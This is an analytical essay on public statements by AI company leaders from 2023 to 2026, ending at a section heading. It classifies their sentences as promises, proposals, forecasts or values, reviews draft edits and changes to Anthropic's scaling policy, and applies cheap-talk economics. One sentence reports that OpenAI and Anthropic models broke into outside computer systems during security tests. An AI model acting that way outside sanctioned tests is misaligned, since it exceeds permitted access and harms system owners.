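# Public essays by AI company leaders: what they said from 2023 on, what followed, and how much weight they deserve

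## What the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia published

Since early 2023 the leaders of the largest artificial intelligence companies have published essays, policy papers and speeches about what AI will bring and how governments should handle it. The first came from four American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia, between February and May 2023. Only OpenAI's text was an essay by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Anthropic issued its text as a company statement. Microsoft's paper appeared under the name of its president, Brad Smith, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote nothing comparable that year. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, made his main statement in a speech to graduating students.

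Such texts have since become a common way to argue about policy. At a G7 meeting in mid-2026, the heads of AI companies sat next to heads of government and proposed their own plan for governing AI, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026).

### What the companies sell and to whom

*AI Is a 5-Layer Cake* (Huang, 2026) divides the industry into five layers, each resting on the one below. From the bottom up, they are energy, chips, infrastructure (mainly data centres), models and applications. This is a chipmaker's view, but it helps to place the four companies, because money mostly moves down the layers, from the people who use applications to the firms that supply the hardware.

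Nvidia is in the chip layer, near the bottom. It designs the processors on which most developers train and run large AI models, and its customers are cloud companies, AI developers and governments. In May 2023 Nvidia described itself as worth nearly a trillion dollars. By March 2026 it was the most valuable company in the world, as the technology newsletter Stratechery noted in *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026). Nvidia earns money whichever developer is ahead, and it earns from free models too. Huang wrote in the same essay that when free models catch up with the best, demand rises in every layer, including chips.

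Microsoft works in both the infrastructure layer and the top layer. It rents computing power to businesses through its cloud service, Azure, and sells them software with a built-in AI assistant, Copilot. It has invested in OpenAI since 2019 and held about 27 percent of the company after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025.

OpenAI, like Anthropic, makes AI models. It sells subscriptions to its chatbot, ChatGPT, and charges businesses that build its models into their own products. Its spending has far exceeded that income. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) conceded that buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue looks "weird", and explained the purchases by a belief in universal prosperity. Investors cover the shortfall, so their expectations of AI matter more to OpenAI than they would to a company funded by its sales. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission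 statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI began as a nonprofit and has since restructured into a for-profit business. By October 2026, VandeHei (2026) was describing it in *How to think about the AI gods* as headed for the stock market.

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, with Dario Amodei as chief executive. It sells its model, Claude, mainly to businesses and programmers. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic in turn agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which runs largely on Nvidia's chips. Anthropic is also a major customer of the data centres of Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI developer (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

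Because of these ties, each company in the group has its own interests at stake when it comments on the others. Microsoft is OpenAI's shareholder, supplier, customer and competitor. Nvidia invests in firms that buy its chips. The companies' interests still differ on particular rules. A requirement that developers get permission before releasing a model would bind OpenAI and Anthropic first, while a limit on chip exports would cost Nvidia first.

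They also disagree about whether developers should give models away. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell access to closed models, which run on computers the developer controls, so customers never hold the model itself. The alternative is open weights. A trained model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are adjusted during training, and a developer who publishes them lets anyone download, run and modify the model. (Open source in the strict sense requires more, including the code and information about the training data.) Open weights can keep a few companies from monopolising AI, as Axios' *AI's manifesto war* explains, but no company can monitor or recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. A strong free model is also a cheaper rival to what OpenAI and Anthropic sell, while it gives people another reason to buy Nvidia's chips.

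### Why 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4, a much more capable model, on 14 March 2023. Politicians reacted within weeks. On 4 May the White House called in the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and on 16 May Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. At the end of May, Altman and Amodei joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei testified before the same subcommittee in July, and Smith and Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, did so in September.

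The companies thus had an audience, but it did not yet share their expectations. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei recalled that people inside the industry suspected AI would reshape every area of policy within a few years. People who judged AI by what it could do at the time saw something closer to the latest consumer app, he wrote, and most of them were hard to persuade that anything beyond leaving the industry alone made sense.

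Some of these statements also came shortly before product launches. Altman's essay came out eighteen days before GPT-4, and Anthropic published its statement six days before the first general release of Claude. Huang spoke within days of a quarterly report that had astonished investors. This timing doesn't show that anyone was insincere, but it means the public encountered the arguments and the products together.

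### The texts of February to May 2023

Altman published "Planning for AGI and beyond" on OpenAI's website on 24 February 2023. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". He argued that AGI could bring abundance and speed up science, but could also bring misuse, drastic accidents and social disruption. Because the possible gains were so great, he thought stopping its development forever was neither possible nor desirable. He therefore favored releasing a series of steadily stronger systems, so that people and institutions could adapt and put regulation in place, and developers could learn from mistakes while the mistakes were still small. He added that OpenAI would significantly change its plans for continuous release if the balance of benefits and risks shifted.

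Altman also pointed to OpenAI's own structure as a safeguard. A nonprofit governed the company, and a cap on shareholders' earnings was meant to reduce the incentive to chase unlimited profit at the risk of catastrophe. For the industry as a whole, he thought it important that developers submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and that major governments have insight into the largest training runs (the long computations that produce a model). He wrote nearly all of the essay as "we", so its commitments are the company's, and readers can hold the company to them.

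Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety* on 8 March 2023. The company's motto had been "show, don't tell", but it said this seemed a good moment to explain its strategy because more people had become aware of progress in AI. *Core views on AI safety* made two main claims. The first was that AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial revolution, perhaps within a decade, because systems improve predictably as developers use more computation to train them, and the computation used to train the largest models had been growing tenfold a year. The second was that nobody yet knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably.

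Anthropic did not claim to know how hard that second problem would be, and it described a range of possibilities. If it was easy, existing methods were already close to sufficient. If it was hard but soluble, a large research effort could prevent catastrophe. If it was insoluble, the company's job would be to gather the evidence and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous systems.

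In the statement, Anthropic also explains why a company so worried about AI should build it. Anthropic held that many serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers therefore need frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, to study what matters most. Anthropic acknowledged that research motivated by safety might speed up the release of dangerous technology. It had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research, and was now releasing it because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. The argument has substance, but it also lets Anthropic do everything a commercial AI company needs to do. Anthropic conceded that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development", though it was referring to its forecasts, not its business.

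Microsoft's paper of 25 May is a different sort of document, longer and closer to legislation. Smith (2023), in *Governing AI*, offered it partly in response to the White House's call for commitments, and set out a blueprint of five points:

- Build on the risk-management framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, had completed four months earlier.
- Require "safety brakes" for AI systems that control critical infrastructure such as the electrical grid, in the spirit of the brakes in elevators and high-speed trains.
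- Divide legal duties according to the layers of the technology, with existing law for applications, and new rules and licences, preferably under a new agency, for the most capable models and the data centres behind them.
- Make AI more transparent, and give academic researchers and nonprofits access to computing resources.
- Form partnerships between governments and companies to deal with the effects of AI on society.

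The second half describes Microsoft's internal controls, including nearly 350 people working on responsible AI and roughly 600 reviews of sensitive uses since 2019. Smith wrote mostly about systems that customers were already buying, while Altman and Anthropic wrote about systems that did not yet exist. He mainly demanded that the people who design and operate AI be accountable to the law and that the machines stay under human control.

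Smith quoted Nadella once in his foreword, using a line from 2016. In 2023 Nadella spoke mainly at product launches and in interviews, and his tone differed from the blueprint's. When Microsoft put an OpenAI model into its search engine Bing in February, he announced that a race was starting that day and that Microsoft would move fast. He told *The Verge* that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance. Nadella was senior to Smith, so his remarks belong beside the blueprint in any account of Microsoft's public position in 2023.

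Huang addressed the graduates of National Taiwan University on 27 May. In the transcript that the newsletter Interconnected published, he says almost nothing about governing AI and presents it as an opportunity. He said AI would create new kinds of jobs, make some jobs obsolete and change every job, and that people would lose their jobs to someone expert in using AI. Agile companies would gain and slower ones would perish. He predicted that within a decade the industry would replace over a trillion dollars' worth of traditional computers with "accelerated" ones, the kind Nvidia supplies chips for. Most of the speech concerns Nvidia's early failures and what he learned from them. Nvidia's own write-up includes the failures but omits the remarks on jobs and the trillion-dollar prediction. The speech has the least policy content of the 2023 texts, and it would be unfair to read a graduation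 address as a policy programme.

### From personal essays to policy campaigns

The next notable essays, which Altman and Amodei published on their own websites, were more personal and bolder about dates. In September 2024 Altman wrote in "The Intelligence Age" that superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, might arrive in "a few thousand days". Lockwood, in notes also titled *The Intelligence Age*, read the essay as declaring that the industry's main technique had succeeded as a route to AGI. Amodei followed in October with "Machines of Loving Grace", a much longer essay on what AI might do for health, poverty, peace and work if all went well. Lockwood also notes that Amodei said such AI could arrive "as early as 2026".

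In January 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model, Amodei published "On DeepSeek and Export Controls". In June, Altman claimed in "The Gentle Singularity" that "the takeoff has started". *Thanks For the Memos* thanked him for sharing his thoughts but objected that he was soothing his readers about a future that would by default go badly. On 30 July, Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, published an open letter announcing that superintelligence was "now in sight" (SiliconANGLE, *Zuckerberg outlines Meta's vision for AI superintelligence*, 2025). Nadella started a blog at the very end of the year. The software developer Manton Reece (2026) wrote that it felt like a personal page because the first post did not mention Microsoft. TechSpot noted that Microsoft was then extending Copilot across Windows and Office with uneven results.

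Amodei opened 2026 with "The Adolescence of Technology", 20,000 words on the dangers of powerful AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Huang's account of the five layers came in March and Altman's statement of principles in April. Amodei's next essay, in June, was closer to lobbying than the earlier essays. Anthropic released it with a legislative proposal on testing frontier models and a policy framework on job losses, and Amodei wrote that the company intended to put substantial money behind them. Waters (2026), in *Nadella Argues AI's Next Battleground Is the Ecosystem, Not Just the Model*, reported Nadella's argument that same month that lasting advantage would go to companies that connect AI to their own data and working knowledge, and not necessarily to those with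 the most powerful model. Microsoft sells the software businesses would use to make that connection.

Several texts then appeared in quick succession, for reasons similar to those in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models broke into outside computer systems during security tests. A Chinese developer had released Kimi K3, an open-weights model of frontier quality. The US government was preparing a procedure for reviewing the most advanced systems, and Axios observed that the texts were meant to influence which risks it would put first. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to test models before release. A joint letter in favour of open weights followed ten days later. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Microsoft organised the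 letter and Nvidia signed it. Amodei responded on 27 July by stating his position on such models. The next day, Zuckerberg (2026) argued for wide access in *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, published in the *Wall Street Journal*. In August he published a longer version as Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. On 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, and Altman and Musk agreed with him the same day.

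Business writer Faisal Hoque found it odd that people who run some of the richest institutions in the world were publishing manifestos, which have traditionally come from outsiders. His explanation, in Fast Company's *What's up with all the tech titan manifestos?*, is that these leaders still depend on other people, because the build-out they describe needs energy, land, capital, favourable regulation and, above all, customers. That seems partly right, but it fits Huang and Nadella better than Amodei's September essay, since a company that only wanted customers would have little reason to ask for slower progress. Some critics did see a commercial motive in Amodei's essay, however, and accused him of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic.

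The leaders use different terms and definitions for advanced AI. Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain, which is a stricter test than Altman's "generally smarter than humans" of 2023. Amodei prefers "powerful AI" and describes it as a country of geniuses in a data centre, while Zuckerberg writes of superintelligence. Two leaders who name the same year may therefore be forecasting different things. The meaning of "frontier" also changes, because the best model of one year is ordinary the next. Hassabis would define it by a set of benchmark scores that his proposed standards body would keep raising.

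The place of publication also doesn't show whether a leader is writing personally or for the company. Amodei's June essay is on his personal site but announces company policy. His July statement, on Anthropic's website, summarizes "my and Anthropic's position" together. OpenAI, by contrast, publishes personal views on a company blog, which it launched in August 2026 and named *Intelligence Age*, like Altman's essay. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) explains that the blog's posts carry a notice saying they convey only their authors' views, not OpenAI's positions.

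**Main texts, February 2023 to September 2026**

| Date | Author | Title or subject | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2023 | Altman, OpenAI | *Planning for AGI and beyond* | Essay on company site |
| 8 March 2023 | Anthropic | *Core views on AI safety* | Company statement |
| 25 May 2023 | Smith, Microsoft | *Governing AI* | Policy paper |
| 27 May 2023 | Huang, Nvidia | Address at National Taiwan University | Speech |
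| September 2024 | Altman | *The Intelligence Age* | Essay on personal site |
| October 2024 | Amodei | *Machines of Loving Grace* | Essay on personal site |
| January 2025 | Amodei | *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* | Essay on personal site |
| June 2025 | Altman | *The Gentle Singularity* | Essay on personal blog |
| 30 July 2025 | Zuckerberg, Meta | Personal superintelligence | Open letter |
| December 2025 | Nadella, Microsoft | *Looking Ahead to 2026* | Post on personal blog |
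| 26 January 2026 | Amodei | *The Adolescence of Technology* | Essay on personal site |
| 10 March 2026 | Huang | *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake* | Essay on company blog |
| 26 April 2026 | Altman | *Our principles* | Signed statement on company site |
| June 2026 | Amodei | *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Essay on personal site, with legislative proposal |
| 14 June 2026 | Nadella | *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable* | Post on personal blog and X |
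| 14 July 2026 | Hassabis, Google DeepMind | *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* | Essay on personal page |
| 24 July 2026 | Microsoft, Nvidia and others | *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* | Joint letter |
| 27 July 2026 | Amodei, Anthropic | Position on open-weights models | Statement on company site |
| 28 July 2026 | Zuckerberg | *The AI Future Is for Everyone* | Newspaper article |
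| 10 August 2026 | Zuckerberg, Meta | *The Future is for Everyone* | Essay on company site |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei | Slowing the pace of AI development | Essay, announced on X |

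## Separating promises from forecasts, values and proposals

To hold a company to an essay, readers must first find the sentences where the company made a commitment. That takes some care in "Planning for AGI and beyond", because Altman used "we" for predictions, wishes, advice and promises. "We expect", "we want", "we think it's important" and "we will" appear close together, so readers can easily remember all of them as things OpenAI said it would do.

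### Four kinds of statement

The philosopher John Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), sorted utterances mainly by their purpose. A description represents how something is, a request tries to get the hearer to act, and a promise puts the speaker under an obligation. Searle borrowed an example from another philosopher, Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from his wife's list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. They leave the supermarket with identical lists. If it turns out that the man bought pork chops instead of bacon, the detective can fix his mistake by changing his list to match the purchases. The shopper can't fix his by crossing out "bacon", because he was supposed to make his purchases match the list.

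A forecast is right if events match it, and the speaker should correct it if they don't. Anthropic guessed in a footnote that the computation used to train the largest models might grow about a thousandfold in five years, which anyone with the figures can check in 2028. In the same footnote, it put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10 percent. That estimate is much harder to prove wrong, since an event with a 10 percent chance usually doesn't happen.

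A promise commits the speaker's own company to doing, or not doing, something that others can observe. If the company acts otherwise, it has broken its word.

Proposals are also about changing the world, but the change would have to come from governments or the whole industry. Smith made one when he called for a new regulator to license the most capable models. A proposal should be judged by whether it would be good policy. A leader who makes one has not broken a promise if no government adopts it, but he should explain why if he lobbies against it.

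Values express what the speaker wants or considers good. OpenAI wanted the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance to be "widely and fairly shared". No event can make that statement false, but a reader can reject the value or doubt that the company holds it. The best evidence of whether the company holds it is what the company does when acting on the value would cost it money.

Some sentences sound like promises but only describe the present, such as Altman's remarks about the cap on shareholders' earnings and the governing nonprofit. Readers could check at the time that both arrangements existed, but OpenAI didn't say it would keep either.

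Political scientists face the same sorting problem with party manifestos, and they have settled on a strict rule. Petry and Duval count a sentence as an election pledge only if it gives unequivocal support to a specific, testable action. "We will" qualifies, but "will consider" and "should" do not. Thomson et al. (2016), in *The fulfillment of parties' election pledges*, likewise look for commitments detailed enough to test after the election. Most of the AI leaders' best-known sentences from 2023 would fail this rule. Petry and Duval also require the party to act within the next term of government, which gives each pledge a deadline. A company has no term of office, so unless it names a date, it can always say that a promise is not yet due.

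### Five questions for a promise

Once a sentence looks like a promise, five questions show how firm it is.

1. Who acts? "Microsoft will" names somebody, while "efforts like ours" spreads the duty over a group.
2. What will they do? An admirer and a critic of the company should be able to agree on whether it happened.
3. By when? A triggering event will do in place of a date, if other people can recognise it.
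4. How could an outsider tell? Many safety measures take place inside the company and leave no public trace.
5. What happens on failure? The answer might be a penalty, a person with the power to step in, or at least a duty to explain in public.

These questions measure how far a statement commits the company, not whether the speaker is honest. A chief executive can sincerely mean a sentence that fails all five, or make a precise promise with no intention of keeping it.

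### The questions applied to the 2023 texts

OpenAI thought it important that developers "submit to independent audits before releasing new systems". This proposal specifies when audits should happen, and Altman's phrase "efforts like ours" clearly includes OpenAI. But he didn't write that OpenAI would undergo an audit, and he left open who would carry it out, what it would cover and whether the public would see the result. The sentence does end with a promise, to discuss audits in more detail "later this year".

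The next sentence is weaker still. "At some point", Altman wrote, it "may be important" for the most advanced developers to agree to limit the growth of compute, the computing power used to make new models. He gave no date or number, and the limit would depend on an agreement with competitors. Because it would apply to the rate of growth, a developer could use more computing power every year and still comply.

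OpenAI wrote that as its systems get closer to AGI, "we are becoming increasingly cautious" in creating and releasing them. The statement describes the present, but most readers will take it as a promise about the future. Nobody outside the company can check that promise, because Altman named no test, delay or cancelled product that would count as caution. The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared the essay to an oil company's pledge to behave responsibly once climate change "starts to be a real threat", which leaves open who would notice that moment and whether the company would want to. Alexander granted that the attitude makes more sense for AI, which may be harmless up to some point and dangerous after it. He also observed that a gradual approach would mean releasing one system and waiting until society had adapted to it before releasing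 the next; OpenAI did not commit to waiting like this.

Anthropic came closer to a firm promise. In March 2023 it said it planned to make commitments "in the near future" that outsiders could read and understand. Under these, it would develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if they could meet safety standards. It also planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models. Anthropic was clear about who would act, fairly clear about what it would do, and had thought about how outsiders could tell whether it had done so. Only the date was vague, and six months later Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties the development and release of more capable models to safety measures. But this was still a plan to make promises, and when Anthropic announced it, nobody could know how demanding those promises would be.

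Anthropic's remark about capabilities research, meaning work that makes models better at tasks in general, is easier to over-read. "We generally don't publish this kind of work", it wrote, explaining that it did not want to speed up progress. This describes current practice, and "generally" allows for exceptions, so a single publication wouldn't contradict it. The remark also covers only publishing, and a company can keep its methods secret while selling ever stronger models. A business with competitors has commercial reasons for secrecy anyway. Yet some people came away with a much stronger impression. According to the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), Amodei gave Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, the impression that Anthropic had committed itself not to advance the frontier meaningfully with a launch. The post concedes that this was never "a hard public commitment".

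"Core views on AI safety" says that in a "near-pessimistic" scenario, where making AI safe is close to impossible, Anthropic's role "could" involve directing "our collective efforts" to safety research and halting AI progress in the meantime. This wording doesn't commit Anthropic to stopping first or alone. Anthropic also didn't specify what evidence would establish that the scenario had arrived, and it warned that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot. It usefully concluded that developers should therefore act as if they might be in such a scenario until they have sufficient evidence that they are not. That puts the burden of proof on the optimists, but it leaves Anthropic to judge what evidence is sufficient.

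Smith made the plainest promises of the three. He said Microsoft would publish an annual report on how it manages AI and would work "over the summer" to put the government's risk-management framework into practice across its AI services. Before releasing high-risk systems, it would have experts try to make them fail or misbehave, a practice called red teaming. These experts would be independent of the team that built the product, which is a real safeguard, but they could still be Microsoft employees. Altman's phrase "independent audits" suggests a stricter check, but OpenAI only recommended such audits, whereas Microsoft promised its red teaming.

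| Sentence, shortened | Kind | Who? | What? | By when? | Visible outside? | On failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: independent audits before release | Proposal | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI: more detail on audits this year | Promise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI: limits on compute growth | Proposal | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| OpenAI: growing caution near AGI | Description | Yes | No | No | No | No |
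| OpenAI: change release plans if the balance of risks shifts | Conditional promise | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Anthropic: publish safety commitments | Promise | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Anthropic: generally not publishing capabilities research | Description | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Anthropic: halt progress if near-pessimistic | Possibility | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
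| Microsoft: annual transparency report | Promise | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft: adopt the risk framework over the summer | Promise | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft: red teaming before release | Promise | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

None of the eleven sentences passes all five questions. OpenAI's promise to say more about audits and Microsoft's promise of a yearly report pass four, and Anthropic's plan to publish commitments comes close. These three probably do best because each promises a document, which is easy to deliver and easy for outsiders to see. The sentences about withholding or slowing a technology matter far more but pass fewer questions.

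The last column has no yeses, though embarrassment is a kind of penalty. Alexander thought that the public could enforce some of OpenAI's apparent commitments and that courts might enforce others. He was referring partly to the company's Charter, an older document that Altman's essay mentions. The Charter does contain an explicit commitment: if a safety-conscious project with the right values came close to AGI first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This wording could leave OpenAI to estimate those odds, define AGI and judge which projects qualify, and Alexander asked who would make these decisions.

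### What Altman changed in his draft

Altman showed the essay to outsiders before publication, including Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about advanced AI. In *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* (2023), Soares published his remarks alongside the draft and final wording, except for passages he redacted at Altman's request.

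| Draft | Soares's comment | Published essay |
|---|---|---|
| If the balance of risks shifts, "we would significantly change our plans" | Too vague to understand fully | Adds "around continuous deployment" |
| Releasing weaker systems serves to "avoid" having only one chance to get it right | It doesn't help avoid the problem | Serves to "minimize" such situations |
| AGI should be "an amplifier of human will" | Better to amplify the best parts of humanity | "an amplifier of humanity" |
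| Aligned models "reliably follow their users' intentions" | This approach leaves out important safety work | Explanation of "aligned" cut |
| Safety and capabilities often have to advance together | Capabilities run far ahead of safety | Adds that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase |

The most instructive change is in the first row, where Soares had asked Altman to spell the sentence out. The added words make it more specific but also narrower. In the draft, OpenAI might have changed any of its plans, including what it trained, while the published version covers only its practice of continuous release. Most of the other edits made the wording acceptable to more people. An "amplifier of humanity" is hard to object to, partly because its meaning is unclear. Soares said that Altman had rephrased some sentences to fit more views of the future, sometimes including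 Soares's, without changing his mind on the main disagreements.

The list of reviewers helps explain why. The AI Alignment Forum's copy of *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) includes the acknowledgements, in which Altman thanks ten people by name. They include Brad Smith and another Microsoft executive, a co-founder of Anthropic, two members of OpenAI's board and several safety researchers. An investor, a competitor, the company's overseers and its critics therefore all saw the text before publication, and an essay that has to be acceptable to all of them will tend to be worded vaguely.

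The drafts don't show much beyond that. Soares was one of many reviewers, so a change that follows his comment may have come from someone else. An edit can reflect a change of mind, a lawyer's advice or a wish for a shorter sentence, and the redacted passages might support a different reading. A reviewer's approval of particular sentences isn't an endorsement either. Soares marked many with "+1" and still thought OpenAI was on track to "get everyone killed", adding that "the actions are what ultimately matter, not the words". Anthropic's statement and Microsoft's blueprint were presumably edited too, so it would be unfair to hold the edits against OpenAI just because only its drafts are visible.

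### Common misreadings

Readers can easily mistake a proposal for a promise, and companies sometimes encourage this. Smith put a box in the blueprint with the heading "Microsoft commitments to an AI licensing regime". In it, Microsoft undertakes to share its knowledge with governments, help them define what a licence should require and support enforcement. Only governments can create such a regime, and if they never do, Microsoft has almost nothing to do and has broken no promise. Careful readers also make this mistake. Alexander wrote warily of "things that look like commitments" in OpenAI's essay, but a few paragraphs later concluded that the document "represents a commitment to move from safety laggard to safety model".

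Another error is to read a company's text as one person's belief. In "Core views on AI safety", Anthropic wrote "many of us" and "most of us", and acknowledged internal disagreement about how far capabilities would jump as computation increased. The estimate of more than 10 percent therefore isn't Amodei's forecast, and a different number in one of his interviews wouldn't show that he had contradicted himself. OpenAI's essay names Altman as its author but speaks for the company. Promises in either text should be attributed to the company, since the obligation should outlast whoever is chief executive. The texts Altman and Amodei wrote in the first person are better evidence of what each of them expected.

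Conditions also get lost in retelling. Altman made a conditional offer to change OpenAI's release plans. A reader who commented on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Soares's remarks understandably took this to mean that the company was ready to stop continuous release "if things go south". But Altman offered to "change" the plans, not necessarily to stop releasing, and OpenAI would still judge whether things had gone south.

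The same thing happened on a larger scale with Anthropic's RSP. Early versions committed the company to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026) points out that a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors weren't adopting similar ones. Many people nevertheless took the pause commitment as binding, and Anthropic failed to correct them. Readers should have checked the footnote, but Anthropic deserves more of the blame because it described the policy as a public commitment and benefited from the trust this earned.

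### The case for vagueness

OpenAI and Anthropic both warned in 2023 that they couldn't plan far ahead. OpenAI wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made planning in a vacuum "very difficult". Its footnotes gave two examples from its own history. It started as a nonprofit but found that it could not raise enough money that way, and it used to believe it should release everything it made but came to think this was wrong. A firm promise on either point in 2015 would have bound OpenAI to a plan it later considered a mistake. Anthropic cited the saying that "planning is indispensable, but plans are useless", although it was describing its research programme, where few people would want fixed promises anyway.

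Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision of Anthropic's RSP that dropped the pause commitment, gives the fullest defence of flexible wording in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which he wrote in a personal capacity. He argued that a rigid commitment makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if it has guessed the future correctly, but harder to do the right thing if it has guessed badly. In the second case, staff may spend scarce time on a measure that adds little safety, or meet the requirement as written while ignoring its purpose. Williams and Freund describe a further danger, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher level of capability, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

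These are serious arguments, even from someone with a stake in the outcome. But Karnofsky's own account also supports firm commitments. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical or biological weapons, because meeting a stated standard forced many busy teams to cooperate. A company that doesn't know when AGI will arrive can't give a date for slowing down, but it can still say who will make the decision, what evidence they will look at and how soon the public will hear of it. Alexander suggested much the same to OpenAI, asking for firmer plans that state what would activate its commitments and what it would then do.

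Anthropic has since moved some way in this direction. In the RSP's third version, Anthropic (2026) separated the measures it would take whatever its competitors did from those it recommended to the whole industry. It also added a list of safety goals, which it called public but non-binding, and promised to publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months. Keeping the goals flexible but the reports on a schedule is a sensible way to handle uncertainty. Williams and Freund object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, with outside review only in narrow circumstances. But they prefer the new arrangement to a pause commitment they never expected Anthropic to honour. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still puts the industry recommendations in their own section, so readers no longer have to pick them out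 from the company's promises.

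## When a public statement is evidence of intent

The wording of a promise doesn't show whether the company means it. Since the 1970s, economists have studied situations like this, where one party knows something that another wants to find out and has a reason to distort the truth. Their models suggest asking how far the speaker's interests differ from the reader's, and what someone who didn't mean the statement would lose by making it.

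### What cheap talk can convey

Cheap talk is a message that takes no money or effort to send and brings the sender no penalty if it proves false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who hears the message and then takes an action that affects them both. When their interests differ enough, the sender reveals at most which of a few ranges the fact falls into.

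Suppose a legislator wants to know how cautious an AI company is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and thinks every value equally likely. She wants to trust the company as much as it deserves. The company wants slightly more trust than it deserves, and economists call the difference, b, the sender's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the trust she gives and the trust that side wants.

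When b = 0.1, a company at 0.5 would claim 0.6 if she believed exact figures. She would learn to subtract 0.1, and the company would then claim more. But two rough messages are stable. Companies below 0.3 admit to low caution, and companies above 0.3 claim high caution. She responds to each message with trust at the middle of its range, which is 0.15 for the low message and 0.65 for the high one. A company at 0.3 would like trust of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both responses, so it has no preference. Companies below 0.3 do better with the low response and companies above it do better with the high one, so none gains by lying.

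The dividing point is 0.5 − 2b, which falls as the bias grows and reaches zero at b = 0.25. At that bias or above, every company claims high caution and the legislator learns nothing. Finer distinctions require a smaller bias. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives the limits for this version of the model: three distinct messages require b below 1/12, or about 0.083, and four require b below 1/24. With a bias of 0.1, the legislator can therefore get at most two distinct messages.

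Even so, those two messages remove 63 percent of her average squared error, so cheap talk can be quite informative. The flattering message covers 70 percent of the scale and the unflattering one only 30 percent, so an admission narrows the possibilities more than a boast does. On this view, Anthropic's concession in 2023 that its own research might speed up the release of dangerous technology deserves more attention than its expressions of concern.

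The bias can change while the facts stay the same. Jain and Roy describe a regional manager who advises headquarters on how much capacity to build. She likes running a large division, and a good sales forecast makes her want to expand by even more than headquarters does, so her account of local conditions is least credible when the market looks best. Similarly, a chief executive's forecast of rapid progress deserves less trust when the company is raising money or preparing to sell shares.

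In the worst case, the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is. If a company would oppose a rule however dangerous its models were, a legislator learns nothing useful when it calls them safe. But the company may still be able to make credible comparisons. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the example of a seller with two goods and a customer who will buy at most one. The seller earns the same from either, so he can credibly say which is better, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a leader who ranks two risks may be worth listening to, as long as the company's profits don't depend on the order.

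Wolitzky also points out that every cheap-talk game has an outcome in which the listener ignores all messages, so the sender has no reason to make them informative. Readers who dismiss everything a company publishes can help bring about this outcome.

Real executives do face penalties for lying, since employees may resign and investors may sue. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) describes a continuum from people who can lie without penalty to people who can withhold information but can't lie about it. Penalties for lying can make messages more informative. A forecast about superintelligence is close to the no-penalty end, because nobody can show that its author didn't believe it. A figure for the number of safety reviews a company has carried out is nearer the other end.

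### When a cost makes a signal credible

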